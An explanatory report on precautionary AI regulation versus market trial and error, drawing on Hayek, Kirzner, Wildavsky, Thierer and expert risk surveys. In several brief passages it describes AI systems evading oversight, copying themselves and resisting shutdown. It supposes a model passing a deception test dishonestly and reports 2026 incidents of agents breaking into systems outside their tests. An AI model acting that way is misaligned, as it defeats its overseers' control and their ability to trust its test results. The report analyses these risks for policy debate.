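# Market discovery, precautionary regulation and the risk of AI catastrophe

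## What the dispute is about

Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether society should restrict artificial intelligence because of serious harm it might cause, or only after it has caused such harm and people can see what went wrong. Most of the disagreement concerns the case of a laboratory that wants to train an AI model much stronger than any it has built. Nobody, including the laboratory's own engineers, knows in advance exactly what the model will be able to do. Someone has to decide whether the laboratory needs permission to start and, if so, who should grant it and what evidence would be enough.

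Laboratories have so far mostly made that decision themselves. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported one such case at the AI company Anthropic, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in November 2026. However, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert estimated a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

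The question is pressing because frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can now program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long stretches. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that these abilities make it plausible for an AI system to design its own better successor. AI already writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing the whole field (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that heads of the companies have since called for a slowdown, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving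 China the advantage.

### Rules before harm and remedies after it

A precautionary rule restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm. A licensing rule would require an AI laboratory to get a regulator's approval before starting a training run. A cap might limit the computing power used in a run, and would apply to careful and careless laboratories alike. A testing rule would let a laboratory train a model but not sell it until evaluators had checked, for instance, whether it could help a novice grow a dangerous virus.

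Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that California and New York already require developers to publish a framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks. This requirement is much milder than having to ask permission.

Remedies after the fact leave a laboratory free to train and sell a model, and apply only if something goes wrong. Under liability, injured people can sue, and the prospect of paying them gives the laboratory a reason to take care beforehand. A recall takes the model off the market, which is easy while it runs on the laboratory's own servers but nearly impossible once other people have downloaded copies.

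Reputation works without courts, because customers and staff can leave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that rivals take much more interest in the practice after a few such messages. This is an executive's account of their own firm, so it warrants some caution, though the mechanism is ordinary. The essay also asks for binding legislation, so Amodei evidently does not think reputation is enough.

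The two approaches differ in timing and in the knowledge they require. A licensing official has to assess a model that does not exist yet, while a judge in a liability case can examine a real injury and hear from witnesses and from experts who can reconstruct what happened. The judge is in a much better position, provided that the harm leaves a functioning court and a defendant who can pay.

### Three kinds of harm

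Most of the damage that new products do is limited and can be repaired. For example, an AI agent with access to a firm's computers might delete the customer records. The firm would restore a backup, lose a week's trade and bill the supplier, and the supplier's next version would require a human to confirm any deletion. Everyone involved would survive the loss and could use what they learned from it.

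A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, whether or not recovery is possible. Recovery is often possible. For example, if attackers used AI to shut down a country's electricity grid for a month in winter, many people would die and the economy would shrink, but engineers would rebuild the grid, and legislators would have strong reason to rewrite the rules before the next winter.

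Ruin is a loss that makes further trials, and therefore further learning, impossible. Human extinction is the clearest example. A permanent loss of human control over AI would also count, even if everyone survived, because people who saw the mistake could no longer correct it. Ruin is the most extreme kind of catastrophe, and it differs from other kinds more because it can't be corrected than because of the number of deaths. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would not be ruin because the survivors could still change course.

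Even a small harm can go uncorrected if it is an externality, the economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision and that is not included in the price. The firm with the deleted records had a contract and could complain. Someone who catches a virus that a stranger designed with AI never bought anything from the laboratory that built the model, and the model's price does not include the illness. Externalities can also be good. When one laboratory discovers a problem with a training method through an embarrassing failure, its competitors learn about the problem for free.

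A choice or harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it without an unacceptable sacrifice, regardless of its size. Publishing a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, is irreversible even if it never causes harm, because nobody can collect all the copies. Delay can be irreversible too. If a regulator holds back a stronger model that would have sped up the search for a drug, allowing the model later cannot save patients who died in the meantime.

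A probability distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. A car insurer pays for thousands of collisions a year, none of which affects the total much, so ten years of accounts are a good guide to the eleventh. An earthquake insurer may have thirty quiet years and then pay out more for a single earthquake than in all thirty combined, so the quiet years are poor evidence of its average annual costs. A long run of small, well-handled AI incidents is good evidence that the technology is manageable if harms from AI resemble car accidents, but weak evidence if they resemble earthquakes.

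### Which AI harms, and how likely

The dispute is about the largest kinds of harm AI could cause. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to them, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. The first covers AI-aided pathogens and AI-aided attacks on infrastructure such as power and communications. In the second, a system would evade oversight, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sets out some critics' objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Harms in those areas are real, but the argument for restricting a model's training before anyone has used it rests mainly on loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and pathogens.

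The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Later, in September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe come from people's judgment, since there are no past cases to count. They depend a great deal on which event people are asked about.

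Forecasters think a comparatively modest AI disaster is likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate prediction) said 70%, and the general public said 35%. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A society could recover from an event of that size and learn from it.

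Another study used a higher threshold for catastrophe and still produced large numbers. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance, within five years, of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. The researchers used the Delphi method over three rounds in late 2025. As IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains, experts give anonymous ratings, see their peers' reasoning and then revise. The study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale. An expert could therefore give a high number with a purely financial disaster in mind, so the one-in-five figure is not an estimate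 of the chance that millions die.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about a far worse outcome, a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The panel was to assume first that AI progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and then that it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers follow.

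| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said the gap between the rows arises because faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This explanation matters for the laboratory's case because it links the danger to the pace of development, which a rule could change.

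Estimates of the probability of ruin vary most. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority who gave very high answers pulled the mean well above the median. The paper's own subjects, who had chosen to attend an event on the topic at Harvard, averaged about 50% beforehand, which shows how much the estimates depend on who is asked.

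In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and, on distant questions, for predicting what other forecasters would say. Well-known individuals have given higher estimates. Axios lists Amodei at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

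In another survey, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat did not feature prominently in the answers. This conflicts with the 2023 figures less than it seems to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

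Estimates of the worst outcomes run from under 0.5% among superforecasters to as much as 25% from Amodei and about 50% in the self-selected Harvard audience. These people do not all define the event the same way, and nobody has a reliable method of narrowing the range, so anyone deciding about the training run has to do so without a trustworthy number.

### The two positions

One side argues that regulation blocks the competition through which society learns what works and what is safe. This report calls that the discovery argument. It comes from economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets bring out knowledge no central authority could collect. On this view, an official who refuses a laboratory a licence doesn't know whether the refusal is right, and the refusal prevents anyone from finding out. Supporters therefore favour permissionless innovation, a default policy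 under which people may try new technology without prior approval and deal with harms afterwards.

On the other side, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues for precaution in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. When a technology carries a real risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, Tokson argues, policymakers may do best to pick the policy with the least bad worst case. Tokson was responding to AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by computer scientists who hold that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

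A person's profession does not reliably predict their position in this dispute. In July 2026 more than 200 people, over half of them economists and more than a dozen of them Nobel laureates, signed a letter asking policymakers to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*. Amodei wants legal speed limits but opposes a general pause.

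The two sides disagree first about how much a small chance of disaster should weigh against large and likely benefits. Better forecasts would only partly resolve this, because two people who both put the chance of disaster at 2% can still disagree about whether to proceed. The two sides also disagree about whether researchers can learn how to make a model safe before it is widely used. If a laboratory can discover a model's dangers only by training it and releasing it widely, researchers learn little during a delay. But if they can make progress on safety without scaling up the models, a delay gives them time to do so. The dispute also concerns who bears the harm, because a laboratory that would pay for only a fraction of a pandemic's damage has too little reason to prevent one.

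Both camps cite technologies from history, some that became safe through accidents and others whose accidents were too harmful to learn from. Both also have complaints about regulators. When an agency blocks a useful product, nobody can identify the people harmed as a result, and established firms may welcome rules that keep newcomers out. When Amodei asked in June 2026 for the government to have legal power to block dangerous AI, Axios expected more accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

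The last disagreement is about whether warning will come in time. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried forecasters together. The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their minds after real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Their position is reasonable if such demonstrations arrive early enough to act on. The first substantial evidence on whether they do comes from the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into systems outside their tests.

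## How markets discover what regulators cannot know

The discovery argument grew out of a debate about socialism between the world wars, when economists disagreed over whether a central planning board could run a modern economy as well as markets do. In *The Economic Calculation Debate*, the economist Israel Kirzner says this debate helped Hayek and other economists of the Austrian school work out their view of the market as a process of discovery. They aimed their case first at planners and later at regulators, and some parts of it apply to AI better than others.

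### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that no single mind, a planner's included, ever knows everyone's wants, every resource and every technique. Millions of people each know a fragment of these facts, and the fragments often contradict each other. If one mind knew them all, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic.

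Hayek concedes that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. He is more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper may earn a living by finding cargo for half-empty tramp steamers, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Hayek thinks this knowledge is as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique.

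People can't simply report what they know to a central board. To compile statistics, officials must group things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. A table can show that a country has 900 idle lorries, but not that one of them is parked next to a warehouse that needs emptying today. By the time the board has the table, the lorry may have gone. Some knowledge can't be put into a report at all. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that people could not list many of their most useful skills for a government agency, because those skills consist largely in recognising an opportunity when it turns up.

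Hayek concludes that the person on the spot should decide. That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek uses the market for tin to show how little is enough. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. A manufacturer who doesn't know the cause still sees the higher price and uses less tin, perhaps by switching to another metal. The price of that metal then rises too, so its users also economise. Tens of thousands of people adjust, although perhaps only a handful know why. From the price they learn the one fact they need, which is how much scarcer tin has become compared with other things. Hayek claims only that they "move in the right direction", not that they all adjust perfectly.

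The concession to experts matters more for AI than for tin. Whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus is close to a scientific question, because the answer is much the same in every town and evaluators can test for it. Whether the model is useful to a particular insurance office depends on that office's files, staff and customers. The 1945 argument is therefore strong against an official who wants to decide what people should use AI for, and much weaker against one who tests for a specific danger. But some dangers also depend on local circumstances. For example, an AI agent might delete a firm's records only because the firm labels its folders in an unusual way.

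### Competition as a way of finding out

The tin example concerns facts that somebody already knows. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek argues that competition also uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown. He points out that nobody would hold a race if they knew in advance who would win. Economists' models of "perfect competition" assume that everyone already has the relevant information, which leaves competition nothing to discover. In real markets, people compete partly to find out what is worth producing.

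Before anyone sold AI coding assistants, for instance, no survey could have shown how much programmers would pay for one, because the programmers themselves didn't know. Companies had to offer the product and see who bought it. Some companies were bound to be disappointed, and Hayek regards such disappointments as essential because they work as negative feedback, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature, and bring people's plans into line with each other.

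Hayek also warns that the discovery process will fail if a majority can stop a few people from experimenting, because most people change their habits only when someone else's success forces them to. This is a clear statement of the case for permissionless innovation, but Hayek was writing about poorer countries adopting better ways of working, and in the same passage he expressly sets aside the role of competition in technological progress. Applying the lecture to frontier AI therefore goes beyond what he argued in it. The extension is reasonable, since Hayek thought competition mattered most where people had the most left to discover.

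### How an error shrinks

Kirzner (1982), in *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process*, explains how markets correct themselves. People base their decisions on guesses about what others will do, and some of those guesses are wrong. Suppose one firm translates contracts for $200 each, believing that nobody can do it for less. Another firm uses an AI model and charges $50, believing that nobody would pay more. Both are wrong, and anyone who notices the gap between their prices can profit by buying translations at $50 and reselling them at $150. As more people do so, the first firm has to cut its price and the second learns that it can raise its own, so the gap narrows and the easy profit disappears.

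Losses correct the opposite mistake. A company that overestimates demand for its chatbot can't sell enough subscriptions to cover its costs, so it changes the product or gives up. Kirzner applies the same reasoning to innovation, arguing that someone who creates a new product has noticed a use for existing resources that everyone else had missed. He calls this ability to notice "alertness" and admits that economists know very little about where it comes from.

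The mechanism works only if outsiders are free to enter the market. Kirzner does not require many sellers, because even a dominant firm has to stay alert if a newcomer could take its customers. The small number of frontier AI laboratories therefore does not by itself undermine his argument. A licence that newcomers cannot get would be a much more serious obstacle.

Kirzner defends markets for how they correct errors, so his argument does not depend on their outcomes being efficient. Many other economists defend free markets by arguing that prices are usually close to the level that balances supply and demand, which critics can dispute by pointing to monopolies or badly informed buyers. Kirzner agrees that markets are always full of errors, because tastes and technology change long before anyone could correct every error. He asks whether an institution produces a "reasonably steady and significant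 flow of (correct) mutual discoveries". An overpriced model or a useless chatbot is not evidence against this view, because such errors give someone a reason to do better.

Errors that cost nothing to the people who make them and offer no profit to anyone who notices them would count against Kirzner. A laboratory whose model helps one user in ten million to design a pathogen might lose no revenue until people started dying. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, raises a related problem about innovations whose prices don't reflect the harm they do.

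### Four ways in which regulation fails

Kirzner used this account to criticize regulators in his late-1970s essay *The Perils of Regulation*. He names four failures, which he calls the undiscovered, unsimulated, stifled and wholly superfluous discovery processes. Kirzner mostly discusses rules about prices and quantities, but the 1982 paper mentions unsafe toys among the problems that prompt calls for regulation. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky later made a similar argument about safety.

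Regulators overlook the market's discovery process when they see a fault and assume that the market will not correct it. Suppose that legal chatbots sometimes invent court cases, so legislators require a lawyer to check every answer. If rival vendors were already winning customers by linking each citation to the published judgment, the rule would impose an expensive remedy for a fault that was about to disappear.

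The unsimulated discovery process is a problem even for able and selfless officials, because they cannot reproduce the profits and losses that guide a business. Suppose a regulator requires a licence for any training run above a certain amount of computing power, and sets the threshold ten times too low. A firm that misjudged its market so badly would lose money, and its competitors would gain from the mistake. Nobody at the agency loses income when a harmless model waits six months for approval, or can make a fortune by finding a better threshold. Officials get feedback from courts, elections and accidents, but they seldom learn from these about useful products that never appeared.

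A stifled discovery process is harder to see, because a rule can block activities that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose that only approved makers of medical devices may sell AI advice about health. A pharmacist might have found that a general-purpose model was very good at spotting dangerous drug combinations, but had no reason to look because selling the service would have been illegal. The pharmacist never applies for a licence, so the agency never refuses one and has no record of a loss. Kirzner concludes that regulation can do damage without causing a shortage or any other visible failure. He may well be right, but his critics can fairly object that nobody can count discoveries that were never made. His reasoning would apply to good rules as well as bad ones.

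Wholly superfluous discovery happens when a rule creates new ways to make money and people look for them. After Berlin froze many rents in 2020, a company began buying landlords' furniture and leasing it to their tenants, because the freeze did not cover furniture. A cap on the computing power of a single training run could lead AI laboratories to divide one large run into several smaller ones. Engineers would spend months on a problem that existed only because of the cap, and officials would then need another rule to close the loophole. Companies would also have more reason to lobby, which can end in regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees.

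*The Perils of Regulating COVID–19* applies Kirzner's framework to a danger to life. It argues that American pandemic policies, including stay-at-home orders and stimulus programmes, stifled discovery and drew entrepreneurs into activities that would not otherwise have existed. Pandemic rules resemble AI safety rules more closely than a rent freeze does, because they were partly meant to protect third parties. But even if such rules did hidden harm, they may have prevented more harm than they caused.

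### Can anyone check the argument?

Hayek accepted in the 1968 lecture that no one can empirically verify the theory that competition discovers facts in the cases where it matters. Competition is useful only where nobody knows the relevant facts in advance, so nobody can work out what share of them it has found. Researchers could set up an artificial market in which they knew all the facts and see whether traders discovered them, but Hayek thought the result would be of little interest.

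Hayek replies that science is in the same position. Nobody can prove scientifically that scientific methods are the best ones, and people trust them because they have produced better results than the alternatives. Similarly, he argues, people can observe that societies that rely on competition discover more than those that don't. He thought history "emphatically" confirmed this.

This is a good reply to someone who wants to abolish markets, but it helps less in deciding about a particular regulation because it compares whole societies. Successful market economies have also licensed medicines and certified aircraft, so their success can't show whether a licence for training AI models would do more harm than good. Hayek also insists on comparing a market with the real alternatives to it rather than with a perfect ideal. That seems right, and by the same standard an agency that makes mistakes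 may still be better than no agency.

In *Epistemic problems in Hayek’s defence of free markets*, Benson (2024) uses Hayek's own premises to argue against his case for free markets. On Benson's reading, Hayek judges institutions by whether they improve a randomly chosen person's chances of achieving their aims. Hayek thinks he can apply this test without measuring anyone's welfare, because people in a market use their own knowledge for their own purposes and bear the consequences of what they do. Externalities undermine this reasoning because some of the harm falls on others.

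If a laboratory publishes a model's weights, thousands of firms might benefit while millions of strangers face a slightly higher risk of dying in an engineered epidemic. To know whether a person picked at random is better off, someone would have to weigh the firms' gains against the strangers' risk. Hayek denies that any outside observer has the knowledge to do this. Benson argues that a follower of Hayek must therefore either stop claiming that free markets do better than regulated ones where externalities are important, or accept that observers know enough to make the comparison. But if observers know that much, regulators probably do too.

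Defenders of markets can reply that Benson's conclusion doesn't favour regulation either, since he says that Hayek's premises frequently rule out claims about welfare both for and against the free market. Defenders could also follow Kirzner and judge institutions by the flow of discoveries instead of by welfare. This reply is weaker, because Kirzner values discoveries for helping people to achieve their goals, and avoiding a fatal illness is one of those goals. Benson's objection therefore seriously weakens the case for leaving pathogen risks to the market, but it hardly affects the case for letting companies compete to sell a better chatbot, where most of the harm from a bad product falls on the people who chose to sell or buy it.

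### Whether AI could give planners the knowledge

AI might also weaken the argument by giving a central authority much of the information that Hayek thought it could never have. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI "may have fundamentally changed the nature of the game", even if Hayek was right that decentralised economies work better.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, identify two ways this could happen. AI can make explicit the local know-how that used to exist only in people's heads, and it increases how much information a decision-maker can handle. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes their model as one of a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs". A branch manager who alone knows how to deal with local customers has to be free to make decisions about them. If an AI system learns the same skill from the manager's messages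 and records, headquarters can make those decisions itself and coordinate them with decisions about every other branch. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They find that early evidence largely fits these predictions, although they also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation.

Economists in Hayek's tradition can answer that much economic knowledge arises only when people trade. Benson describes their view that people acquire practical know-how through activities such as trading or practicing a skill. An AI system might learn from old records how a manager dealt with complaints, but those records would not show what customers would pay for a service nobody had offered. The system could forecast the price, perhaps very well, but someone would still have to offer the service to test the forecast.

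AI therefore threatens Hayek's 1945 argument, about using knowledge that people already have, more than his 1968 argument about creating new knowledge. Even the large firms in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's predictions would be very different from central planners as long as they had competitors. A firm that used AI to run a thousand branches from its headquarters could still lose customers to a rival that noticed something the headquarters had missed.

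Heavy reliance on AI could also reduce the supply of new knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model an economy in which people make less effort to learn as AI recommendations improve. If the recommendations become accurate enough and people cut back their effort enough, the general knowledge that this effort produced eventually vanishes, even though each person still receives excellent advice. A planner who relied on AI to gather what people know could face the same problem, though the paper is not about central planning.

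## The case for trial and error in AI safety

Hayek and Kirzner wrote mostly about prices, products and methods of production. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to physical danger. He had just published an article arguing that a society that refuses all risks runs the greatest risk of all when, in March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Within days, Wildavsky wrote a letter to the journal *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), about whether the accident had refuted his article.

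Wildavsky thought it had not. In the letter, he attacked a standard he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try a new technology without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can give that guarantee about something new, so the standard rules out all new technology. Even trying to meet it is extremely expensive, because someone has to eliminate one imaginable accident after another. Wildavsky also argued that the standard makes people less safe. The first models of a machine are usually unreliable, and engineers make later models safer by fixing the faults they find as people use it. A regulator who forbids the first model therefore prevents the safer ones from being built.

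Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* developed this into a general theory of how taking risks makes life safer. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes a free society as one in which very many people make "small forays into the world". Some of them get hurt, but everyone else sees what hurt them and can learn to deal with it. Suppose a thousand firms let AI agents answer customers' emails, and a few of the agents promise refunds that their firms don't owe. Those firms lose some money and limit what their agents may promise. By the time a bank considers letting an agent approve loans, managers know that agents need limits and have some idea where to put them.

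In this theory, people learn from accidents as they learn from prices and losses in Hayek's and Kirzner's, but accidents are a poorer guide. A trader who notices a gap between two prices can profit from it, but someone who notices that a product is dangerous earns nothing unless customers will pay for a safer one or a court makes the manufacturer pay for injuries. A rise in the price of tin reaches every buyer, whereas news of an accident spreads only if someone works out the cause and reports it. A bank whose agent approved bad loans, for example, might blame the economy instead.

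### Wealth, variety and concentrated risk

Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing predicted dangers, with resilience, the ability to recover from dangers nobody predicted. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, and that it depended on wealth and variety.

*Richer is Safer* (Wildavsky, 1981) found that between 1870 and 1970 almost every increase in wealth came with an increase in safety from accidents and disease. In British data, people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. Regulation that makes a society poorer can therefore cause deaths. It can also use up resources that people will need later, because money spent on removing a remote risk is no longer available for responding to an unexpected one (Scarlett, *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Wildavsky).

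In a favorable review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) agreed that economic growth had made people safer on average over the long run, but doubted that a small increase in wealth always does so. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer. This doubt matters for AI because most frontier laboratories are in countries that are already rich. Faster growth from AI might still pay for vaccine factories and better hospitals, which would make an epidemic easier to survive, but these would be no help if a disaster killed everyone.

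Wildavsky illustrated his case for variety with energy. Solar power is small in scale and needs no central coordination, but a change in the climate or an unexpected demand for continuous power might make it inadequate. Nuclear power could cope with both but has problems of its own. A country with several sources of energy can respond to trouble with any one of them.

Wildavsky feared that strict prevention would destroy this variety. Guarding against every conceivable danger is so expensive that small organisations cannot compete. As they disappear, innovation slows and a few large organisations carry most of the risk. He conceded that serious accidents might become less likely, but thought an unexpected event would be more likely to turn into a catastrophe. Large organisations tend to respond uniformly, and their response is likely to be late and wrong. Society would also have already used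 up the resources it needed for recovery on prevention.

Suppose an expensive licence leaves only two AI laboratories in business, and the regulator makes both use the same test for whether a model is deceiving its users. If a model at one laboratory learns to pass the test dishonestly, a model at the other probably can too, and no competitor will have developed a different test.

However, variety protects people only against some kinds of harm. When one power source fails, the others can still supply electricity, but a virus designed with one laboratory's model will also infect the customers of every other laboratory. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster that spreads to everyone, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single laboratory. To be as safe as the single laboratory, the ten would have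 to learn enough from each other to cut each one's chance to about 0.1%. They might manage that, but the analogy with power stations gives no reason to expect it.

### What Wildavsky would have restricted

Wildavsky accepted more prevention than some people who cite him against regulation acknowledge. In the 1979 letter, he wrote that society must balance anticipation and resilience, because relying on resilience alone would overload its capacity to respond. He proposed guarding in advance against only the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the others as they appeared. On this wording, a severe danger can warrant prevention even if it is unlikely.

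He would also have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry. He thought this unlikely, and expected nuclear power to lose to its competitors if it turned out to be more expensive or more dangerous. He worried about dependence on a single source, so he would not have required proof that reactors were unsafe before limiting them. The same reasoning would apply if most hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely on one frontier model. A single flaw could then disable all of them at once, even if the model had an excellent record until then.

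A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had considered a society in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, they wrote, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They treated this as an exception to the normal case, in which people react to what has already happened, so they were not endorsing precaution in general. But their criterion was whether society could recover, which also distinguishes ruin from other catastrophes. *Searching for Safety* likewise accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

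In a review, Katzman tries to say when each strategy works. Anticipation is useful for a familiar technology whose accidents are not catastrophic. With an unfamiliar technology, it is hard to know what to prevent, so a general ability to deal with emergencies may be more useful. This leaves out unfamiliar technologies whose accidents might be catastrophic, which is how people worried about frontier AI describe it. Katzman partly recognized the problem, remarking that pessimists could still say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons and genetically engineered microbes.

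Wildavsky argued that an assessor who adds an extra margin to a risk assessment in order to be "conservative" counts the badness of an outcome twice, because the assessment already includes how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. This was his reply to the claim that a prudent person should simply avoid the worst outcomes. The objection is good when the assessor has reliable probabilities. Nobody has them for an AI catastrophe, so it is much less clear that anyone has properly counted how bad one would be.

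### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer has done more than anyone to bring Wildavsky's ideas into debates about digital technology. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he argues that people should generally be free to innovate without permission, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He says this is "not an absolutist position" and doesn't object to families or firms taking their own precautions. A precaution that makes sense for one company may still be a bad rule for everyone.

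Thierer applied this argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft posted on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He argues that because programmers revise algorithms constantly and nobody can predict most of the ways they will fail, a precautionary rule is likely to restrict harmless products while missing the harms that nobody thought of. He prefers remedies after the fact, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. He also complains that regulators cut short learning from experience in nuclear power and other fields, and that they seldom revisit their own rules. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated only once. An old rule can still be right, but few AI rules from 2022 would suit the models of 2026.

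The philosopher Nick Bostrom has objected that we cannot rely on trial and error for risks that threaten humanity's existence. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, replies that precaution does not automatically follow. Bostrom admits that halting technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which Thierer says would itself be a catastrophe. Thierer adds that many countries would ignore a ban, and that restrictions could deprive people of technologies that reduce other dangers. This reply is convincing against stopping technology in general, but it has little bearing on a proposal to test one laboratory's largest model before release. As Thierer acknowledges, Bostrom favours only "limited curtailments" of invention, slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

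*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, a 2026 essay from the International Center for Law & Economics, is the most direct recent application of Hayek to AI regulation. It argues that the usual dispute over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI misses the main problem, because neither has the knowledge to determine what AI should become. It adds that even if they did, politicians would gradually turn limited oversight into extensive control. Jeffrey Depp, who wrote the essay, goes further in a summary for the Committee for Justice, *CFJ Op-Ed*, contending that better data and forecasts will not cure this ignorance because uncertainty is part of innovation. Few experts foresaw what people would do with the internet or smartphones. Depp still wants rules for AI, but ones that leave room for decentralised experiment.

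Depp is probably right that no official knows what AI should become. But like Hayek's 1945 argument, this is a much stronger objection to planning the uses of AI than to testing for a specific danger. If nobody can ever foresee the consequences of AI, that also weakens Depp's case for trial and error, because nobody can know in advance that AI's errors will be small enough to learn from.

Other writers accept the same limits on knowledge but reach different conclusions. An essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, begins with Hayek and argues that regulators' limited knowledge should shape how they write rules, but not whether they act. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, warns against giving policymakers a single big tool for everything called AI. Stout thinks the hard question is where a particular risk arises and whether a proposed remedy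 targets that point. Testing whether AI systems help users with pathogens would meet that standard fairly well, unlike requiring a licence for every large computer program.

By September 2026 Thierer was also applying Hayek to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. His City Journal article *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* compares alignment to central planning. He writes that alignment is not "a computable math equation" and asks whose values the systems should follow and who would impose them. These are good questions about what a chatbot should say about religion or politics, but they matter much less when an AI agent breaks into computers outside its test, because its developer did not want that either. Engineers can try to prevent such a break-in without first deciding what a good society looks like.

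### Grave harms with a low or unknown probability

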